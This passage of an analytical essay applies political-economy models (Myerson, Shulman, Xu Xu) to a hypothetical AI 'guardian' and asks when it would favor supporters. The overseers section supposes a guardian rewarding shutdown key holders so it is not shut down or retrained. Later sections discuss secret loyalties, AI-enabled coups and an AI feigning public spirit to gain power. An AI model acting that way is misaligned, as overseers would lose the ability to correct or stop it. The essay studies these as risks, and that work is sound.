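In Myerson's example, the ruler has an income R of 90 a year, discounts the future at a yearly rate r of 0.05, and pays 30 captains 2.5 each because a challenger arrives every five years on average. Suppose the challengers stop coming (their arrival rate λ is zero). If she keeps paying n captains a wage of y, her position is worth (R − ny)/r. With a payroll of 75, she keeps 15 a year, which makes her position worth 300. If she pays nobody, she keeps all 90, and the value rises to R/r, or 1,800. Any payment lowers this value, so she has no use for supporters. She also couldn't credibly promise to reward any, because everyone can see she would gain by breaking the promise.

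Her promises don't lose credibility steadily as challenges become rarer. For a ruler with a weak court, whose captains can only desert her when the next challenger arrives, Myerson's formula gives the following limits if the other numbers stay the same:

| Average time between challenges | Strongest rival force against which she can recruit anyone |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 16 captains |
| 20 years | 25 captains |
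| 100 years | 14 captains |
| 1,000 years | 2 captains |

As battles become rarer, the ruler at first finds it easier to keep supporters, because captains who seldom have to fight accept lower wages. Once battles are more than about 20 years apart, she needs captains so seldom that she would rather keep the money.

A strong court, which can bring her down at once, changes the result. Suppose she has to win one last battle and will never face another challenger. If she and her rival each recruit the force that suits them best, each will have 135 captains. The winner will have to pay each of her captains 0.5 a year forever, because they could still depose her. That comes to 67.5 a year, three-quarters of the island's income. A ruler is therefore free of her clients only if she has no outside challengers and her own supporters cannot remove her.

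Myerson assumes that a ruler can govern between battles without her captains' help. In Myerson's example, two peasants arrive at the same ripe field, and both lose if they fight over it. If the ruler says that the harvest belongs to one of them, each does best to obey because he expects the other to obey too. Her power over such disputes depends only on a shared belief that she has it, and she doesn't have to pay anyone to believe it. A guardian that settled disputes over water or radio frequencies could hold power in the same way. But a ruler whose position is secure can also sell her decisions for anything up to the value of the harvest, so she may favor people who pay her even when she no longer needs anyone's support.

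### Copies instead of clients

A guardian could do without human soldiers and officials if it had other agents that shared its goals. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes how this might work for brain emulations, programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. An operator could save an emulation's state, test its loyalties in staged situations, and then run as many copies as he liked. He would let each copy work only briefly, then replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state before experience could change its values. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

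Such copies could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy, and there could be enough of them to assign one to every resident. None would need a bribe or a pension, because each would already want the plan to succeed. Shulman points out that a government of this kind could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or make a totalitarian one permanent. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent software in general.

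Shulman expects superorganisms because an emulation that accepted deletion would produce more than one that insisted on surviving. It could work a short shift at its best and then make way for a rested copy. In a market where wages had fallen to the cost of computer time, even a small advantage in output could let such emulations drive out the others. The argument depends on some emulations accepting deletion. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if his body is destroyed and an identical one is built elsewhere. Many of those philosophers might still object to being deleted at the end of every shift.

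In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that sufficiently advanced AI could run an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years. Digital workers need not age or die, and they can check their goals against exact stored copies. An institution staffed by them would not need to hand out rewards to win over each new generation of officials, as human institutions do.

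Giving every post to a copy could be favoritism if outsiders would do some of the work better. Whether a shared goal counts as a qualification depends on the job. An official who wants to save lives is better suited to managing an epidemic than one who doesn't. A guardian could prefer copies for this reason and still pass the stranger test, provided it would also appoint an outsider who could prove he had the same aim. It would fail the test if it preferred copies because they would keep it in power. Outsiders would then lose their chance of a post, even though the copies would not value the posts as rewards.

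### What surveillance replaced in China

Monitoring might also reduce a ruler's need to buy support, because she could find her opponents instead of paying everyone to stay quiet. The political scientist Xu Xu (not the Xu who studied colonial governors) tested this idea in China in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020). He divides a regime's opponents into radicals, who might organize a protest, and moderates, who might join one. A ruler who can't tell them apart can discourage the moderates by giving everyone welfare and other benefits. If she can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper.

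Suppose a county has 1,000 discontented residents, of whom 50 are radicals. If the police arrest 50 of the 1,000 at random, they will catch two or three radicals on average. If surveillance lets them choose correctly nine times in ten, they will catch 45, and the county can save much of what it was spending to keep the other 950 content.

China installed its surveillance system, the Golden Shield Project, in some places earlier than in others. The first phase linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the local police got an alert and could stop him. The second phase added street cameras, which pilot counties received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu used data on about 3,000 counties to compare changes in those that had the system with changes in those that didn't. The spending records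 covered 1994 to 2007, and a list of 4,531 political detentions covered 2006 to 2017.

Counties with the system spent more on police, prosecutors and courts, and arrested more activists. They spent less on welfare and provided fewer public goods. The comparison assumes that the two groups of counties would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is less certain for the first phase, because the early group was about 40 prefectures that the ministry had praised for finishing on time, and these may have been better run in general. But the results held when Xu allowed for past repression and matched similar counties.

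The study does not show that surveillance reduced payments to insiders. Welfare and schools benefit broad groups, and Xu did not measure what county leaders gave to police chiefs, party officials or friendly businessmen. Some of the extra security spending may have gone to the people who operated the system. A human ruler with better surveillance may therefore do less for the public while continuing to reward her supporters. A guardian that automated the police as well as the cameras could also stop paying the operators, but no government has yet tried this.

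Surveillance may also become less effective over time. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that people in China at first comply more because they feel watched, but that the effect weakens as they get used to surveillance and learn what they can get away with. A guardian could not count on the fear of being watched to keep people obedient for decades. It would have to act on what it saw, which requires either loyal people or machines.

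### Whom a guardian would still depend on

No guardian starts out with an army of copies. While acquiring one, and afterwards, it may depend on others who can refuse to help. Favoritism is most likely to benefit the guardian when it can't verify their service, it can withhold their reward, and no outside authority can enforce agreements.

A guardian needs people to build it, pay for its computers and give it authority. The conditions for favoritism may all hold at this stage, since the guardian can't be sure who will stand by it, can reserve future benefits for those who do, and may one day be too powerful for any court to restrain. Any favoritism would go to its developers, its investors and the officials who backed it early. The potential gain is also largest at this stage, and Tarsney expects most agents to accept large sacrifices for a good chance of near-absolute power.

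The founders would have to worry about what happens after the guardian succeeds. Myerson argues that nobody would knowingly help a future tyrant to power, and treats Stalin and Ivan the Terrible as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them. An AI that could prove it would keep its promises might avoid this problem and recruit founders more easily, but it would owe them a privileged share long after it had stopped needing them. If the promise covered their heirs, the AI would be maintaining a hereditary aristocracy despite having no family of its own.

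Some people, the overseers, may keep the power to shut the guardian down or retrain it. Suppose ten overseers each hold a key and shutdown takes seven keys. The guardian is then safe if four of them refuse to use theirs. If shutdown takes all ten keys, the guardian needs only one overseer on its side, but if it takes one key, the guardian needs all ten, and each can demand a favor. Requiring many keys protects the guardian from a single reckless overseer, but it also means the guardian can protect itself by doing favors for fewer overseers.

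The key holders are few enough to reward privately, and the guardian can see who turned their keys. Regularly replacing them at random would help, because a person who will hold a key for only a month has little to offer. Laws against gifts would also help, as long as someone could enforce them. A guardian that wanted people to be able to correct its mistakes would have no reason to reward key holders for not using their keys, and might report any who offered to hold back.

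A guardian that faces another AI of similar strength may need allies. It might then favor governments and weaker AI systems that took its side, even if others had a better claim to its help. Shulman describes a possible substitute for allies, in which two powers that distrust each other form joint inspection teams with copies from each side. Each member could warn the world if the other side cheated, but only in short public messages that left little room for codes. The operators would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they could not take military secrets home.

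Copies could also make war more tempting. In another of Shulman's examples, a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would destroy 90 percent of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would each face a nine-in-ten chance of death. A superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies, so it might prefer war to rewarding allies for their support.

A guardian needs chips, electricity and repairs, and it may need people to tell it which bridge is unsafe or which official is lying. If it is subject to the courts, it can sign an ordinary contract with any competent firm. If it is above the courts, nobody can make it pay, so a firm has to rely on the prospect of future business. The guardian also has to trust the firm not to sabotage the equipment and its informants not to mislead it. Like Board's patron, it would then tend to keep its existing partners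 rather than switch to somewhat better newcomers.

The guardian's dependence on suppliers may end when it can build its own factories and sensors, but favoritism may get worse just before then. A supplier who expects to lose the guardian's business in two years has less to gain by staying honest than one who expects to keep it for twenty. The guardian would have to pay him more each year to keep him honest, and adding a new supplier on the same terms would also cost more.

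Copies begin with the guardian's goals, but experience may change those goals. If each copy has a 0.1 percent chance per day of developing different goals, about 3 percent will have changed after 30 days, 31 percent after a year and 97 percent after ten years. Replacing every copy after 30 days would keep the share of changed copies low, but the guardian would lose what the old copies had learned. It could save an experienced copy and use it as the new model, though this would also preserve any change in that copy's goals.

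For jobs that take years to learn, the guardian may therefore have to rely on veterans whose aims it no longer fully shares. If it can't inspect their goals, it may need to reward them for staying loyal, which would make them clients in the same sense as human officials. The calculation also assumes that copies change independently. If the saved state contains a hidden flaw, every copy made from it may fail at once, so the guardian has a reason to employ some outsiders even if they are harder to trust.

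### Loyalty that others build in

In all these cases, the guardian would grant favors because it gained from them. A guardian might also favor certain people because its makers trained it to. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses this danger. The head of a government or a company could replace human staff, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that obey only him. Or a developer could build a system that appears to serve everyone but has a secret loyalty.

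Changing who has power over the guardian would help to show whether it chose favoritism to win support or its makers built in a loyalty. Suppose a minister sits on the board that renews the guardian's mandate, and the guardian gives contracts to his friends. If it does this to win his vote, it will switch to his successor's friends when he leaves the board. If its makers built in a loyalty to him, it will keep favoring his friends after he leaves. Secret loyalties are harder to detect, because the guardian may wait years before acting on them.

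Chosen favoritism and built-in loyalty also need different remedies. Larger boards and independent courts can reduce what a guardian gains by choosing favoritism, but they don't change the goals it was trained to have. To prevent built-in loyalty, outsiders would have to inspect the training and the finished system, and no single person could control both.

Built-in loyalty is weak evidence for convergence, because the guardian has not discovered that favoritism is useful. The people who build in that loyalty do have a strategic motive. A president who relies on generals has to keep them content, but he could replace them with an army of loyal machines. The generals, and the engineers he needs to build the machines, have reason to stop him while he still depends on them.

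Someone who seized power with AI would also be taking a serious risk. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that he would have to trust the AI to hand that power over, and couldn't easily use people to control it. If the AI's training went wrong, he would have removed everyone who could have helped him resist the guardian, which would have no need to reward him.

### A ruler with no reason to serve anyone

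A ruler who needs nobody's support has no reason to trade favors for it, but she also loses a selfish reason to provide schools and hospitals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, similarly argues that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As machines take over this work, institutions could stop serving human interests even if no AI seizes power.

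This argument has some historical support. Myerson notes that military competition has often pushed states to extend political rights, from ancient Greece to modern Europe, because rulers needed the loyalty of larger armies. A ruler with automated armies would not need to grant rights in exchange for loyalty. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores a related danger, an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

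But an agent can have reason to help someone it doesn't depend on. Parents care for infants who can do nothing for them in return. A guardian might protect people because protecting them is its final goal, and independence would then make favoritism less likely. If nobody can remove the guardian, a favor sets back its goal without making its position any safer. The relief agency that gave four of its ten contracts to the council's friends would give all ten to the best bidders if the council had no power over it.

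This reply depends on the guardian having the right goal and keeping it. An AI, like a person, might pretend to be public-spirited to gain power, then show its real aims once it was secure. Its goal could also be biased without anyone intending it. If most of the people who judged the guardian's answers during training came from a few rich countries, it might learn to give those countries' problems more weight than everyone else's. Nobody could make such a guardian change by threatening to withdraw support.

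### Three guardians

The earlier example of a leader with a budget of 100 and a population of 1,000 can be used to compare guardians that answer to different groups. If the guardian spends the whole budget on public goods, each person gets a benefit worth 5. One guardian answers to a board of five and needs three votes to stay. Another answers to the whole population and needs 500 votes. A third answers to nobody. When a guardian needs votes, a challenger can offer to spend the whole budget on the voters who bring it to power. Voters have a discount factor of 0.9 and care only about what they receive. The table shows roughly what an ordinary person gets each year:

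| The guardian answers to | If its final goal is to help people | If it wants the budget for something else |
|---|---|---|
| A board of five | 4 | 0 |
| The whole population | 5 | 5 |
| Nobody | 5 | 0 |

The guardian with a board has to give about a fifth of the budget to three board members. It spends the rest on public goods if it wants to help people, and otherwise keeps it for its own project. The guardian that answers to everyone has to provide public goods whatever its goal, because a challenger would offer them if it didn't. The guardian that answers to nobody does as much good as its goal requires, which may be none.

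In this example, ordinary people are never better off with the board than without one, because its members use their power only to enrich themselves. Honest members could dismiss a guardian with a harmful goal, which is the main reason to have a board. Their honesty matters more than it would on an ordinary committee, since the guardian can tempt them with an entire budget. A secret ballot would make it harder to reward individual votes the way the Singaporean government rewarded apartment blocks. But with only five voters, the result alone reveals a good deal about how each member voted, and a guardian capable of protecting humanity might be able to work out the rest.

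A board can also restrain favoritism in how a guardian treats people outside it. Myerson argues that a ruler's supporters can enforce any rule whose violation would make them stop trusting her. His example is the expansion of the Chinese civil service around 980, which assured former courtiers of kingdoms absorbed by the Song Empire that they would get a fair share of official jobs. More of the population later gained these rights. A board drawn from rival countries might likewise insist on impartial rules because no member trusted the guardian to favor his own side. Such rules protect outsiders only if breaking them would also alarm the members, so the guardian could still cheat someone whom nobody on the board cared about.

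The table probably makes the broad public look better than it would be in practice. Few voters could judge a guardian's work for themselves, so they would depend on auditors and journalists. The guardian could then try to win over those few people instead of serving the public. It might also look for local leaders who could deliver blocks of votes, or use its knowledge of individual voters to offer private benefits to those who would decide the result. It would then need fewer supporters, even though everyone kept the right to vote.

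Voters may also undervalue protection from rare disasters, which is the guardian's main purpose. Suppose it spends 20 of its 100 each year to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have a 1 percent yearly chance of happening and would cost each person 500. The protection is worth 5 a year to each person, while the same money would buy visible public goods worth 1. But in 99 years out of 100 no catastrophe would have happened even without the protection, and a challenger could promise to spend the 20 on something voters can see. A guardian that refused to cut the protection might lose its post, so it could buy the votes of a few influential people. It would have a stronger reason to do this if it understood the danger better.
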